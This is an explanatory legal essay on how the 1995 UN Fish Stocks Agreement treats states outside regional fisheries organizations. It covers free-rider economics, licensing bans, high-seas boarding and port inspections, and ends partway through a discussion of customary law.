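# Binding Non-Members and Free Riders under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement

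## Why states outside a fisheries organization can undo its limits

The United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement (1995) is a treaty on fishing for stocks that no single country controls. It covers straddling stocks, which live partly in a country's waters and partly on the high seas, and highly migratory stocks such as tuna, which travel long distances through both. Groups of states manage many of these stocks through regional fisheries organizations, which set binding limits for their members. Under the Agreement, a state that neither joins the organization nor agrees to apply its measures may not fish the stock. Lawyers disagree about which states this rule binds, and it is unclear how effective the rule is compared with blunter tools such as closed ports. Both questions matter because, for reasons of both law and arithmetic, a few states outside an organization can undo what its members achieve.

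### The freedom to fish and the duty to cooperate

The basic law is in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which entered into force in November 1994. A coastal state controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 nautical miles from shore. On the high seas beyond that zone, Article 87 of the Convention gives every state, including landlocked ones, the freedom to fish. Article 89 bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of the high seas, so no state can turn a boat away as its owner.

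The high seas have no general police force. Under Article 92 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a vessel's flag state, the state where it is registered, has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions. Suppose a patrol ship from a member of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization finds a non-member's trawler fishing a stock that the organization has closed. The patrol's crew can photograph the trawler and complain to its government, but they cannot arrest it unless the flag state has agreed to this by treaty. The flag state may never have accepted the closure. An owner who dislikes a member's rules can also sometimes re-register a vessel in a country that has not accepted any of them.

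Governments guard this principle closely, even those that favour stricter fishing rules. Overheid.nl's *Agreement for the implementation of the provisions of the United Nations Convention*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces the declarations states made on joining the Agreement. Austria, Spain and the United Kingdom each declared that nothing in it may conflict with the freedom of the high seas, and that it gives states no new jurisdiction over fishers based on their nationality rather than their vessel's flag. Such declarations have limited legal weight. The Agreement allows no reservations, and Canada and Chile said they would not consider themselves bound by any declaration meant to change its effect. Still, the three states plainly did not think they were giving up much of the flag principle.

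The freedom to fish has carried conditions for a long time. Under the United Nations (1958) convention on high-seas fishing, which states concluded in Geneva, the right was already subject to a state's treaty obligations and to the interests and rights of coastal states. The 1982 Convention has a fuller set of conditions, in four consecutive articles:

- Article 116: all states have the right for their nationals to fish on the high seas, subject to their treaty obligations, to the rights, duties and interests of coastal states, and to the articles that follow.
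- Article 117: all states have a duty to take the measures for their own nationals that conservation of the high seas' living resources requires, or to cooperate with other states in taking them.
- Article 118: states whose nationals fish the same stock, or different stocks in the same area, must enter into negotiations on conservation measures. "As appropriate", they must also cooperate to set up regional fisheries organizations.
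- Article 119: states must design catch limits on the best scientific evidence available to them, so as to keep or restore stocks at levels that can produce the "maximum sustainable yield", roughly the largest catch a stock can replace year after year. They must share catch data, and their measures may not discriminate against the fishermen of any state.

Two articles of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea deal with the stocks that the Agreement later covered. Article 63(2) obliges the coastal state and the states fishing for straddling stocks in the adjacent high seas to "seek" agreement on conservation measures, directly or through a regional organization. Article 64 contains a similar duty to cooperate over highly migratory species.

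These articles are weak because they only require states to negotiate, cooperate and seek to agree, without settling what happens to those states' fishing if they fail. A state that refuses to talk and puts no limits on its fleet is in breach, but one that attends every meeting, finds each proposed quota too small, sets itself a generous limit and keeps fishing can reasonably argue that it has done its duty. Articles 8 and 17 of the 1995 Agreement close that gap by allowing access to the stock only to states that join the organization or apply its measures.

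Fisheries organizations set the limits. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) describes them as bodies that the Convention recognizes as a means of cooperation, and whose members adopt binding decisions. Some manage one kind of fish across an ocean, as the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas does. Others, such as the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, manage several stocks in one region. According to the United Nations' *The UNFSA Toolkit*, they are open both to coastal states in the region and to distant-water fishing nations, whose fleets come from elsewhere. A state that stays out of an organization but formally agrees to apply its measures is called a cooperating non-member.

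A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it (the third-party rule, or *pacta tertiis*). Each fisheries organization is established by treaty, so its catch limits do not by themselves bind states that have not joined.

### What an outsider earns

Suppose three equal states fish one stock. The more boats they send, the thinner the stock becomes and the less each boat earns. If the yearly profit per boat, in units of currency, is 6 minus one hundredth of the total number of boats, the three states together can earn at most 900 a year, and with 600 boats they earn nothing.

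If the three states manage the stock jointly, they do best with 300 boats, 100 from each. Every boat then makes 3, and each state earns 300. If one state leaves and fishes as it pleases while the other two still act as a pair, its best choice is to send 200 boats, and the pair's best reply is to keep its existing 200. Total fishing rises to 400 boats and profit per boat falls to 2. The state that left now earns 400, while the other two earn 200 each, a third less than before, even though their own fishing hasn't changed.

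| Arrangement | Boats from each state | Total boats | Profit per boat | Profit of each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three manage the stock together | 100 | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| One leaves, two stay together | Leaver 200, others 100 | 400 | 2 | Leaver 400, others 200 |
| All three fish alone | 150 | 450 | 1.5 | 225 |

The bottom row of the table shows why the other two states would stop cooperating too. Once the first state has left, each remaining partner earns 200 by holding back but would earn 225 if the pair broke up and all three states fished alone. Each state would then earn a quarter less than under joint management, with 50% more boats on the water.

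These figures follow from the standard Gordon–Schaefer model of a fishery, which combines H. Scott Gordon's economics with Milner Schaefer's biology. In the model, the size at which a stock settles under steady fishing falls linearly as total effort rises. Each boat's catch is proportional to the size of the stock, and the price of fish and the cost of running a boat are fixed. Profit per unit of effort therefore also falls linearly and equals a − bE, where E is total effort and a and b are constants. A single manager maximizes total profit, E(a − bE), by choosing E = a/(2b), which gives the joint maximum of a²/(4b).

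With n independent players, each chooses its own effort, taking the others' effort as given. They settle where each exerts a/((n + 1)b). Profit per unit of effort is then a/(n + 1), so each player earns a²/((n + 1)²b). Dividing by the joint maximum gives

**each player's share of the joint maximum = 4/(n + 1)²**

An organization whose members act together counts as one player. If one state stays outside it, there are two players (n = 2) and each earns 4/9 of 900, or 400, which the organization's two members split. If all three states act alone, n is 3 and each earns 4/16 of 900, or 225.

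The formula also implies that a state gains more by leaving a larger organization. If the states are equal, each member gets an equal share of the joint maximum, while a state that leaves gets 4/9 of it as long as the rest stay together. Leaving is therefore profitable once there are three or more members, but not with two, because half is more than 4/9. In an organization of ten with a joint maximum of 900, a member would earn 90 and a lone leaver 400.

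A far-sighted member might stay if it expects its departure to end all cooperation, because it would then earn 225 rather than 400, less than the 300 it earns by staying. The same risk does not deter a newcomer. Suppose a fourth state, which has never fished the stock, considers sending boats while the original three are still cooperating. It earns nothing if it stays away. If it fishes from outside and the members keep cooperating, it earns 400, more than the 225 it would earn as an equal member. Even if cooperation collapses and all four states fish alone, it earns 144, which is still better than staying away. Such a state is a free rider because it gains from other states' restraint without limiting its own fishing.

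The model is simplified, assuming equal costs and a single stock that has had time to stabilize, and it leaves out everything else that states want from each other. Taken literally, it predicts that large fisheries organizations will collapse as soon as any member leaves, but several have lasted for decades with outsiders fishing on their grounds. Something outside the model must be keeping their members from leaving. The more modest prediction that does apply to real organizations is that the better the members conserve a stock, the more it is worth to a state that has not agreed to any limits.

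### The 1995 Agreement and who has joined it

Governments took up the problem at a UN conference that held six sessions in New York between 19 April 1993 and 4 August 1995. Delegates worked from negotiating texts for more than a year. The chair issued a draft agreement during the August 1994 session, according to *Summary report, 24 July* (1995) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN talks. The conference adopted the final text on 4 August 1995, and states could sign it from 4 December 1995 to 4 December 1996.

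Ratification was slow. Tonga was the first to ratify, in July 1996. The thirtieth state, Malta, joined on 11 November 2001, and the Agreement entered into force thirty days later, on 11 December. Several of the main distant-water fishing nations had still not joined. The European Union and its fifteen member states at the time ratified together in December 2003, followed by Japan in August 2006 and South Korea in February 2008.

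The Agreement now has 96 parties: 95 states and the European Union. It had 94 after Comoros acceded in March 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Sierra Leone acceded on 2 February 2026 (United Nations, 2026) and Albania on 24 June (Overheid.nl). By comparison, the Law of the Sea Convention had 172 parties in June 2026, according to Leticia Carvalho, who heads the International Seabed Authority (Carvalho (2026), in *Thirty-sixth Meeting of States Parties to UNCLOS*).

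The gap between 96 and 172 includes some large fishing states. China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet, signed the Agreement in November 1996 but has never ratified it. Argentina signed on the first day and has not ratified it either. Signing does not make a state a party, because Article 1 defines parties as states that "have consented to be bound". Mexico, Malaysia and Peru have not signed. Peru's absence matters less on the high seas than the size of its catch might suggest, because much of that catch is anchoveta from its own waters. Taiwan has a large high-seas fleet but cannot join UN treaties as a state. Article 1 extends the Agreement, with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities" whose vessels fish on the high seas.

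Being a non-party to the Agreement is different from being outside a particular fisheries organization. China is not a party to the Agreement, but it belongs to the Atlantic tuna commission and its counterpart in the western and central Pacific, and their measures bind it as a member. A state can also be a party to the Agreement and belong to few organizations or none. For a given stock, an outsider is a state that has neither joined the organization in charge nor agreed to apply its measures. The outsider's legal position depends heavily on whether it is a party to the Agreement.

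Suitable legal arguments would differ if trawlers from Panama and Mexico began fishing a stock managed by the regional organization in the northwest Atlantic, and neither country was a member or had agreed to apply its measures. Panama has been a party to the Agreement since January 2009, so it has consented to the rule that bars such states from fishing the stock, and another party could bring a case against it for breaking that rule. Mexico has not accepted the rule, but it is a party to the Convention and owes the duties in Articles 116 to 119. A state that objected to the Mexican trawler would have to argue that those duties, or the customary law that binds states without a treaty, already require it to leave. The argument against a Peruvian trawler would be harder still, because it would have to rest on custom alone or on some other treaty that Peru has accepted. The United Nations (2024)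 status table has no entry for Peru under either treaty, and the two states that have joined the Convention since then are Kyrgyzstan and Cambodia.

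## What the Agreement demands of non-members, article by article

Article 8(3) applies wherever a fisheries organization has the competence to set measures for a stock. States that fish the stock on the high seas, and the coastal states concerned, must either join the organization or agree to apply its measures. Panama has accepted the Agreement's rules, but Mexico has not.

Article 8(4) adds a penalty by giving only members, and states that agree to apply an organization's measures, access to the fish those measures cover. An organization may have competence over a stock for years before its members agree on any limit. During those years, a state that fishes the stock but neither joins nor agrees to apply the organization's measures is already in breach of Article 8(3), but there is no measure yet under which to exclude it. Where no organization exists, Article 8(5) obliges the states concerned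 to set one up or make some other arrangement.

A non-member could also argue that a particular limit is not a conservation and management measure under the Agreement. Article 1, as reproduced by the FAO, defines these as measures that states adopt and apply consistently with international law, as reflected in the Convention and the Agreement. A quota that has no scientific basis, or that discriminates against a particular country's fishermen, arguably falls outside that definition and so does not close the fishery to non-members. This is a respectable argument, but a party that relied on it might have to defend it before a tribunal under Articles 27 to 32.

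Any state with a "real interest" in the fishery may join, though the drafters left that phrase undefined. Members may not set entry terms that exclude such a state or discriminate against it.

### Agreeing to apply the measures

The Agreement contains no procedure for a state that wants to apply an organization's measures without joining, so the organizations have written their own. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), which manages tuna and other highly migratory fish, has fairly demanding rules. Under WCPFC's *Cooperating Non-Members* (2019), the measure now in force, an applicant must write at least 60 days before the commission's compliance committee meets. Its request must include:

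- its reason for wanting the status;
- a commitment to cooperate fully and to make its vessels, and as far as possible its nationals, comply with the commission's measures;
- an explicit commitment to accept boarding and inspection on the high seas;
- full data on its past fishing in the area, details of the vessels it has there now, and whatever other data members have to submit;
- an explicit commitment to pay roughly what it would owe as a member, unless it is ineligible to join.

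The committee checks the applicant's record, including what it did about earlier allegations against its vessels and how well it complied in other fisheries organizations. The commission then decides whether to grant cooperating non-member status, which lasts one year. A cooperating non-member attends meetings as an observer and must comply with every measure. If it breaks one, the commission can revoke the status or impose sanctions.

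In return it gets rather little. The commission decides how much each cooperating non-member may do, and for 2026 it approved eight applicants, with the rights set out in WCPFC's *Cooperating Non-Member Requests for 2027* (2026):

| Cooperating non-member | Main rights in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Bahamas, Curaçao, Liberia | Carrier vessels that take fish from other boats at sea |
| Thailand, Vietnam | Carrier vessels and bunker (fuel) vessels |
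| Panama | Carrier, bunker and some supply vessels, and one fishing vessel that used to fly Ecuador's flag |
| El Salvador | Purse seine fishing, with at most 29 days on the high seas |
| Ecuador | Purse seine fishing, but none on the high seas |

A purse seiner closes a large net around a whole school of fish. The eight have 29 days of purse seine fishing on the high seas between them, plus whatever Panama's single ship can catch. Ecuador had the largest bill for 2026, about $75,600, but no right to fish the high seas. It paid in full and is the only one of the eight that did not apply again for 2027.

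All this seems to conflict with Article 8(4), which on a plain reading gives access to any state that agrees to apply the measures, even without the organization's approval. The two are consistent if the measures a state agrees to apply include the commission's limit for that state, even when the limit is zero. "Access" would then mean permission to take part under the rules, without guaranteeing any catch.

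The arrangement does give the commission El Salvador's consent to its rules, which the Agreement alone could not. El Salvador appears on neither list of parties in United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention*, so it has joined neither the Convention nor the Agreement. To get its 29 days, it nevertheless had to accept foreign inspectors on its vessels, and it consented to the commission's rules one year at a time.

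### The ban on licences

Article 17 deals with states that neither join the organization nor agree to apply its measures. Article 17(1) keeps them under the general obligation to cooperate, which adds little to what the Convention already required. Article 17(2) is much stronger and prohibits them from authorizing vessels flying their flag to fish for the stocks that the organization's measures cover. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin summarized this as keeping non-members' vessels from fishing for such stocks in the organization's area. Their vessels may still fish for other stocks in the same waters.

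The drafters targeted licences because they are a flag state's main means of controlling a ship thousands of kilometres away. Article 18 obliges states to license their high-seas fishing vessels and to prohibit unlicensed ones from fishing. Suppose Belize, a party to the Agreement since 2005, is an outsider for some tuna stock. If Belize obeys Article 17(2), it licenses no boats to fish that stock, so any Belizean boat that catches it breaks Belizean law. Article 21(11) also lists fishing without a valid licence as a "serious violation", which matters when a foreign patrol encounters the boat.

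If Belize issues the licence anyway, it is in breach. The licence also does little to protect the boat, because the same list includes fishing without a quota from the organization where one is required, and a non-member has no quota.

Articles 8 and 17 refer to "States", while the boarding rules in Article 21 refer to "States Parties". Lawyers disagree on whether this difference in wording lets anyone hold Mexico to Article 17(2).

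### Taiwan and the fishing entities

Taiwan cannot ratify the Agreement, so the drafters needed a way to bring in its fleet without calling it a state. Article 17(3) obliges an organization's members to ask "fishing entities" with vessels in the area to cooperate fully, so that the measures apply *de facto* as widely as possible. In exchange, fishing entities are the only non-members promised benefits from the fishery in proportion to their commitment to comply.

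Chen (2014), in *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries*, described this as a way into the regional organizations that leaves the position on enforcement at sea unclear. The western Pacific commission's solution is to apply its boarding procedures between a state and a fishing entity only after the state has notified the commission that they will apply. As of May 2026, seven of the boarding scheme's 17 participants had given this notice (Australia, Canada, the Cook Islands, France, Japan, New Zealand and the United States) and China had not, according to WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections (HSBI) Scheme* (2026).

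Taiwan takes part under the name Chinese Taipei. Its vessels account for 653 of the 1,510 inspections that the commission has recorded since 2008, more than those of any other flag. Taiwan has 20 patrol vessels on the register, but its inspectors have carried out only three inspections.

### Deterring vessels that fish anyway

Some outsiders will ignore these obligations, and the Agreement also sets out how other states must respond. Article 17(4) requires members of an organization to exchange information about non-members' vessels that fish the stock, and to take measures to deter those that undermine the organization's rules. Article 33 requires parties to encourage non-parties to join the Agreement and to deter vessels flying non-parties' flags from undermining it.

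Article 20(7) permits, but does not require, parties that belong to an organization to act against a vessel that has undermined the organization's measures. They may act to keep the vessel from fishing on the high seas in that region until its flag state takes appropriate action. Organizations can set up common procedures for this, such as a shared list of offending vessels. The provision applies to the vessel whatever its flag, which is useful against owners who change registers.

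Articles 17(4), 20(7) and 33 all require states to act consistently with international law. A member may therefore publish a trawler's name, refuse it fuel, or turn away its catch, because it could lawfully do those things before 1995. Arresting a Mexican trawler on the high seas without Mexico's consent was unlawful before the Agreement, and the three articles don't change that. But a member that lets a non-member's ship unload without asking questions may now be breaking its own obligation to deter.

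### What the flag state must do

Articles 18 and 19 place most of the responsibility on the flag state. It must ensure that its vessels comply with regional measures and do nothing to undermine them, and it may authorize a vessel to fish on the high seas only if it can control that vessel. Under this rule, a country that registers foreign-owned vessels for a fee but cannot track them should not authorize any of them to fish there.

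To control its vessels, the flag state must keep a record of those it authorizes, require standard markings, collect timely reports of position and catch, and make vessels carry their licence at sea. Inspectors check for the licence. In 2025 they reported one vessel in the North Pacific without a licence on board, and the secretariat of the North Pacific Fisheries Commission recorded this as a possible breach of both Article 18 of the Agreement and the commission's own convention (NPFC 2026).

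Article 19 obliges the flag state to investigate any alleged violation immediately and fully, wherever it happened, and to report the outcome to the accuser and the organization. If the evidence is sufficient, the flag state must refer the case to its prosecutors. A vessel that has committed a serious violation may not fish on the high seas again until it has complied with the penalty. Penalties must also be severe enough to take away what the offender gained. A free rider can earn so much when others limit their fishing that a token fine would not deter it.

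None of these duties depends on membership. Belize owes them for a tuna boat flying its flag in the western Pacific, even though it does not belong to the commission there. The weakness is that the state that must punish a boat is the one that let it go there. The boarding rules cover cases in which that state does nothing.

### Boarding a vessel on the high seas

Article 21(1) is the largest exception to the flag principle in the Agreement. A party that belongs to a fisheries organization may board and inspect a fishing vessel of any other party in the organization's high-seas area, whether or not the flag state is a member. The flag state gave its consent when it ratified. The procedure runs as follows:

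1. The inspecting state tells the states that fish in the region what identification its inspectors carry, and uses clearly marked government ships.
2. The inspectors show the master their credentials and a copy of the measures, and notify the flag state as they board. They may examine the licence, gear, records and fish. They may use force only as far as they need it for their own safety or when someone obstructs them.
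3. If they find no evidence of a serious violation, they leave promptly. If there are clear grounds for believing that the vessel has broken the measures, the inspecting state secures evidence and promptly notifies the flag state.
4. The flag state has three working days to respond, unless the organization has set a different period. It must either investigate the matter itself or authorize the inspecting state to do so.
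5. If the violation appears serious and the flag state has failed to respond or to act, the inspectors may stay on board. They may require the master to help with further investigation, if appropriate by bringing the vessel to the nearest suitable port.

Even at that last step, the inspecting state can only hold the vessel and gather evidence. It needs the flag state's authorization to go further, for example by imposing a fine. Under Article 21(12), the flag state may step in at any time and take back the vessel, along with the results of the investigation. The inspecting state is also liable for any damage it causes by acting unlawfully or excessively. A flag state can therefore still protect its fleet, but it has to respond to the inspecting state and open an investigation. A state that habitually does nothing risks having its vessels taken to foreign ports.

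Organizations were supposed to adopt their own boarding procedures by August 1997. For any that did not, Article 21(3) lets parties use the basic rules in Article 22. Several organizations have schemes, including those for the northwest Atlantic, the South Pacific and the Antarctic, but others still do not. The EU IUU Fishing Coalition, a group of environmental organizations, has called on the tuna commission for the eastern Pacific to adopt one. ICCAT's *Working document on a high seas boarding and inspection scheme* (2025) records that members of the Atlantic tuna commission were proposing to set aside meeting time in 2026 to discuss theirs. Article 21(3) already allows parties in both commissions to board each other's vessels. The continued calls for a scheme suggest that governments are reluctant to board vessels under that paragraph alone.

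Article 21(15) also allows members to limit boarding among themselves if their organization has another effective way of ensuring compliance. The exemption does not extend to non-members, so a party to the Agreement that has not joined the organization could have its vessels boarded in waters where members do not board each other's.

The western Pacific's boarding procedures are less strict than the Agreement's. Korea's *Proposed Amendments to Conservation and Management Measure on Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2025) reproduces them in full, and the amended version that took effect in February 2026 differs in allowing for electronic monitoring. The procedures include the three-day deadline but have no equivalent of the fifth step, in which inspectors stay aboard and take the vessel to port. Inspectors instead pass their evidence to the flag state and leave any further action to it.

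The deadline has worked fairly well, though the evidence is old. When the commission assessed how promptly members answered notices of serious violations in 2013, 2014 and 2015, the average score was 83%, according to WCPFC's *CMM 2025-07 33 and 36*. Finishing investigations has gone less well. Of the infringements that inspectors alleged between 2021 and 2025, 59 were still under investigation by mid-2026, and another 39 were waiting for any update from the flag state.

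A master can also refuse to let inspectors on board. The flag state must then order the master to accept them and, if the master still refuses, suspend the vessel's authorization and order it back to port. Inspectors in the North Pacific have recorded 13 refusals since 2018.

So far, members have mostly boarded each other's vessels. Vessels from Belize, Ecuador, El Salvador, Liberia, Panama and Singapore, none of which is a member of the western Pacific commission, account for 14 of its 1,510 inspections. The low number could mean that few such vessels were in the area or that inspectors had little right to board them, and the totals don't show which.

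### Vessels without a flag, and vessels in port

Two further powers do not depend on the flag state's consent. The first, under Article 21(17), lets any state board and inspect a fishing boat on the high seas if it has good reason to suspect that the boat has no nationality. If the evidence supports the suspicion, that state may take whatever action international law allows. The Convention also lets states treat a ship that switches between two flags for convenience as if it had no nationality. Such cases are rare, and North Pacific inspectors have recorded one vessel with two flags since 2018. An owner who gives up a strict country's flag without properly acquiring a new one is therefore worse off than one who registers in a country outside the organization.

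Ports are the other exception, because a port is part of a state's territory. Article 23 gives a port state both the right and the duty to take measures that support regional limits. It may inspect the documents, gear and catch of a fishing vessel that is voluntarily in port. It may also prohibit a landing once it has been established that the catch was taken in a way that undermined those limits. The need for proof constrains this power, since a hold full of frozen tuna doesn't show where the fish was caught. The port state may not discriminate between flags, so it cannot inspect only foreign vessels.

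Article 23 doesn't oblige a port state to inspect a set number of ships, and other instruments have had to fill that gap. In April 2026 the members of the North Pacific commission agreed on minimum standards for port inspection. According to Mongabay (2026), this brings them into line with the Port State Measures Agreement, a separate treaty on closing ports to illegal catches.

### One longliner under three flags

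Suppose a New Zealand patrol ship comes across a longliner, a vessel that trails a line with hundreds or thousands of baited hooks, fishing for bigeye tuna on the high seas near Fiji. The longliner's hold contains twice as much fish as its logbook records. New Zealand is a party to the Agreement and a member of the western Pacific commission.

If the longliner flies the flag of South Korea, which is also both a party to the Agreement and a member of the regional fisheries organization, the inspectors announce themselves by radio and board without asking permission. They normally have four hours, but they may take longer if they find evidence of a serious violation, such as a badly falsified logbook. Korea then has three full working days to reply, and must either investigate or let New Zealand complete the investigation. If Korea does neither, New Zealand might want to take the vessel to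 port under Article 21(8), but its lawyers would disagree about whether it could. Article 21(2) requires enforcement to follow the regional procedures, which don't provide for taking a vessel to port, but it also requires those procedures to be consistent with Article 21.

If the same boat flew a Belizean flag, the logbook would hardly matter, because the boat should not be catching this tuna at all. Either Belize would have licensed it in breach of Article 17(2), or the boat would have no valid licence. New Zealand would have the right to board under Article 21(1), since Belize is a party. Yet under the commission's procedures, inspectors who meet a non-member's vessel are to report it, warn the crew that they have done so, and request permission from the master or the flag state before boarding. A cautious officer would ask, but a bolder one could point out that Belize consented in 2005,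 and that regional procedures cannot cancel a right that the Agreement gives to every party in the organization. If Belize then did nothing about the case, New Zealand could bring proceedings against it.

If the vessel flies a Mexican flag, New Zealand's inspectors need consent from the vessel's side to board, because Mexico has not accepted Article 21. Without consent, they can only take photographs and send a report. The three-day deadline does not apply to Mexico. Articles 17(4) and 33 oblige New Zealand and the other parties in the commission to respond, but only with measures that were already lawful.

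The Mexican boat is so free because Mexico is outside both the Agreement and the commission. China is outside only the Agreement, and inspectors in the western Pacific have checked its vessels 462 times since 2008 under the commission's own procedures. In the North Pacific, where China also belongs to the regional commission, its vessels received 53 of the 66 inspections in 2025, or about 80%, almost exactly the Chinese fleet's share of the fishing days. Chinese inspectors carried out ten of the 66, six of them on Chinese vessels. Joining a regional organization can therefore subject a country's vessels to much of the same boarding as joining the Agreement would.

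The Mexican boat's freedom is also limited because its owner has to sell the fish. If Mexico tells New Zealand that the boat is not on its register, the inspectors have reason to suspect that it is stateless and can board it at once. If the registration is genuine and the boat puts into Suva to unload, Fiji can inspect the hold, compare the catch with the logbook and, once it has proof of where the tuna came from, refuse the landing. Fiji doesn't need Mexico's permission to do this, just as it wouldn't need permission from Korea or Belize.

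## The view that every fishing state is bound

The Mexican longliner near Fiji is free to fish only if Article 17(2) does not apply to Mexico, which never accepted the Agreement. Some lawyers argue that it does. Franckx (2000), in *Pacta Tertiis and the Agreement*, took up the question because specialists had given "totally opposing answers".

Three arguments would bind Mexico anyway. One relies on the Convention's duty to cooperate, which Mexico has accepted but Peru has not. Binding Peru as well requires showing either that the Agreement created a regime valid for all states or that its rule has become customary law.

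### A regime valid for all states

Francisco Orrego Vicuña, a professor of international law at the University of Chile, made the boldest claim in *The Changing International Law of High Seas Fisheries* (1999) by identifying the Agreement with an "objective regime", a treaty arrangement that governs all states' conduct in an area, including states that never joined. Rayfuse (1999), in *The United Nations Agreement on Straddling and Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, quotes the passage at length but rejects its conclusion.

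Orrego Vicuña argued that the freedom to fish never included a right to fish without regulation or against the needs of conservation, so requiring states to join a regional organization or apply its measures takes nothing away from that freedom. In his view, every state keeps its right to fish, but the organization sets the conditions for using that right, and its members may lawfully exclude a state that refuses those conditions. He thought the law had long been moving in this direction and that the Agreement only made the result explicit.

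Suppose a Peruvian company wants to send a trawler to catch Greenland halibut in the northwest Atlantic. On this view, Peru has as much right to fish there as Canada or Spain, but it can use that right only by joining the regional organization or accepting its quotas. It can't fish without limits while the members observe theirs. The view relies on the distinction between regulating a right and removing it, because a treaty that abolished Peru's right would plainly break the third-party rule. That distinction depends on Peru being able to join. If the members refuse it entry, or admit it with a quota of zero, the condition is hard to distinguish from a ban.

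The idea of an objective regime comes from the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the modern law of treaties. In 1964 its rapporteur, Humphrey Waldock, proposed an article on such regimes. For a treaty to create one, its parties had to intend, in the general interest, to create general rights and obligations for a particular region, waterway or area of sea. Any state with territorial authority there had to be a party or to have consented. An outside state that did not protest in time would count as having accepted the regime.

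The commission dropped the article because it doubted governments would accept it. Waldock had in any case excluded treaties on the high seas, where no state has territorial authority. Ian Sinclair, a British authority on treaties whom Rayfuse cites, thought the omission left the question open. He read the commission as denying only that objective regimes needed a special rule, not that they exist.

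Supporters can therefore fall back on an older theory, in which a large group of states acts in place of a world legislature. In a 1950 case before the International Court of Justice about South West Africa, Judge Arnold McNair wrote that from time to time a group of great powers or a large number of states creates a new regime by treaty, and it acquires force beyond the parties. The German lawyer Eckart Klein reduced the theory to two conditions, that the parties intend to serve the general interest and that they claim the power to bind everyone. If both are met, a state that stays silent is bound too. Surya Subedi concluded that states already accept such regimes for several purposes, including the regulation of "objects of common use", a phrase that fits high-seas fish fairly well.

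The Agreement easily meets the first of Klein's conditions. The UN invited every state to the conference, and more than 105 took part. Rayfuse accepts that the drafters meant to serve the general interest, since they wanted to conserve the stocks and to stop coastal states from unilaterally extending their control of fishing beyond 200 miles.

The main evidence that the drafters claimed a power to bind every fishing state is their choice of words. The United Nations' *1995 Fish Stocks Agt* (1995) reserves the term "States Parties" for states that it binds, and uses it sparingly. The term appears in the articles on disputes, good faith, liability and dealings with non-parties, and in the boarding rules of Article 21. Elsewhere, including in Articles 8 and 17, the text mostly refers to "States", "flag States" or "States fishing on the high seas".

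The argument gains some force from the contrast with Article 21, which lets inspectors board only the ships of states that have consented. The drafters put no such limit on the duty to stay out of the fishery. They also applied the Agreement to Taiwan's fleet, although Taiwan cannot become a party. They counted the deadline for boarding procedures from the Agreement's adoption, so the deadline passed four years before the Agreement bound any state.

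None of this is decisive, because a treaty can say "States" and mean only the states that join it. The conference chairman also told delegates that the enforcement provisions would apply only to parties. The wording allows Orrego Vicuña's reading, but it is weak support for such a large exception to the third-party rule.

### What the duty to cooperate already requires

A more modest argument does not rely on a new regime. Mexico promised to cooperate when it ratified the Convention, and the Agreement's full title describes it as an agreement to implement the Convention's provisions. On this view, Articles 8 and 17 merely spell out what cooperation means once an organization exists. Mexico would then owe that duty under the Convention, whether or not it accepts the Agreement.

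The text of the Agreement fits this reading. A Convention on Biological Diversity (2016) meeting paper quotes Article 8(3), under which states "shall give effect to their duty to cooperate by" joining an organization or agreeing to apply its measures. States can only give effect to a duty they already have. Article 5, printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1996), similarly refers to states' "duty to cooperate in accordance with the Convention". The meeting paper concludes that an organization's measures are "relevant for all States", not only its members. This wording is cautious, because a quota can be relevant to what Mexico must do without binding it.

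An earlier treaty, which the FAO's members adopted in 1993, rests on the same assumption about the underlying duty. Its preamble, reprinted in the UK Government's *Agreement to Promote Compliance with International Conservation and Management Measures* (2019), recognizes that "all States have the duty" to take conservation measures for their nationals or to cooperate with others in taking them.

Another argument for this view is practical. Suppose an organization sets a catch limit of 10,000 tonnes on scientific advice and divides all of it among its members, and a Mexican fleet then takes another 3,000 tonnes. Mexico can hardly claim to be cooperating with states whose limit it is undermining. To stop undermining it, Mexico can join the organization, apply its measures or stay out of the fishery, which are the same choices the Agreement gives.

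This seems right for a state that puts no limit on its fleet. It is less convincing if Mexico negotiates seriously, caps its own catch at 300 tonnes, puts observers on its vessels and sends the organization its data. The Convention does not expressly require Mexico to stop fishing if the talks fail. The law of treaties gives weight to a later agreement on what a treaty means when it reflects the view of that treaty's parties generally. Fewer than 100 of the Convention's 172 parties have accepted the Agreement, which weakens the argument that it shows how states now understand the duty.

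An advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave the argument some support in April 2015. Seven West African states, acting through their Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission, had asked what duties a flag state has when its vessels fish illegally in other states' waters. The tribunal said the flag state has a duty of "due diligence". It must take the measures needed to keep its vessels from fishing illegally there, including enforcement, and it is liable if it fails to do so, but it does not have to guarantee that every vessel complies. The tribunal found this duty in the Convention, so it also covers flag states outside the West African commission.

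The tribunal also held that where the Convention requires states to seek agreement on conserving shared stocks, they must consult in good faith and make a substantial effort to arrive at effective measures. A state that attends every meeting, rejects every quota and keeps fishing would struggle to meet that standard.

But the tribunal confined its opinion to the exclusive economic zones of the commission's members and did not decide what a flag state owes on the high seas. Its advisory opinion is also not binding. The tribunal relied on the Convention's articles on flag-state control and on protecting the marine environment, which apply on the high seas too, so a similar duty of diligence probably exists there. It is less clear what that duty would require. Senegalese law determines which fishing is illegal in Senegal's waters, but no coastal state's law applies on the high seas, and a flag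 state's duty to prevent illegal fishing does not show that an organization's quota is law for a state outside it.

### Custom before and after 1995

A customary rule exists when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires them to. In 1969 the International Court of Justice accepted that a treaty rule can become custom and bind states that never join the treaty, but warned that courts should not lightly conclude that it has.

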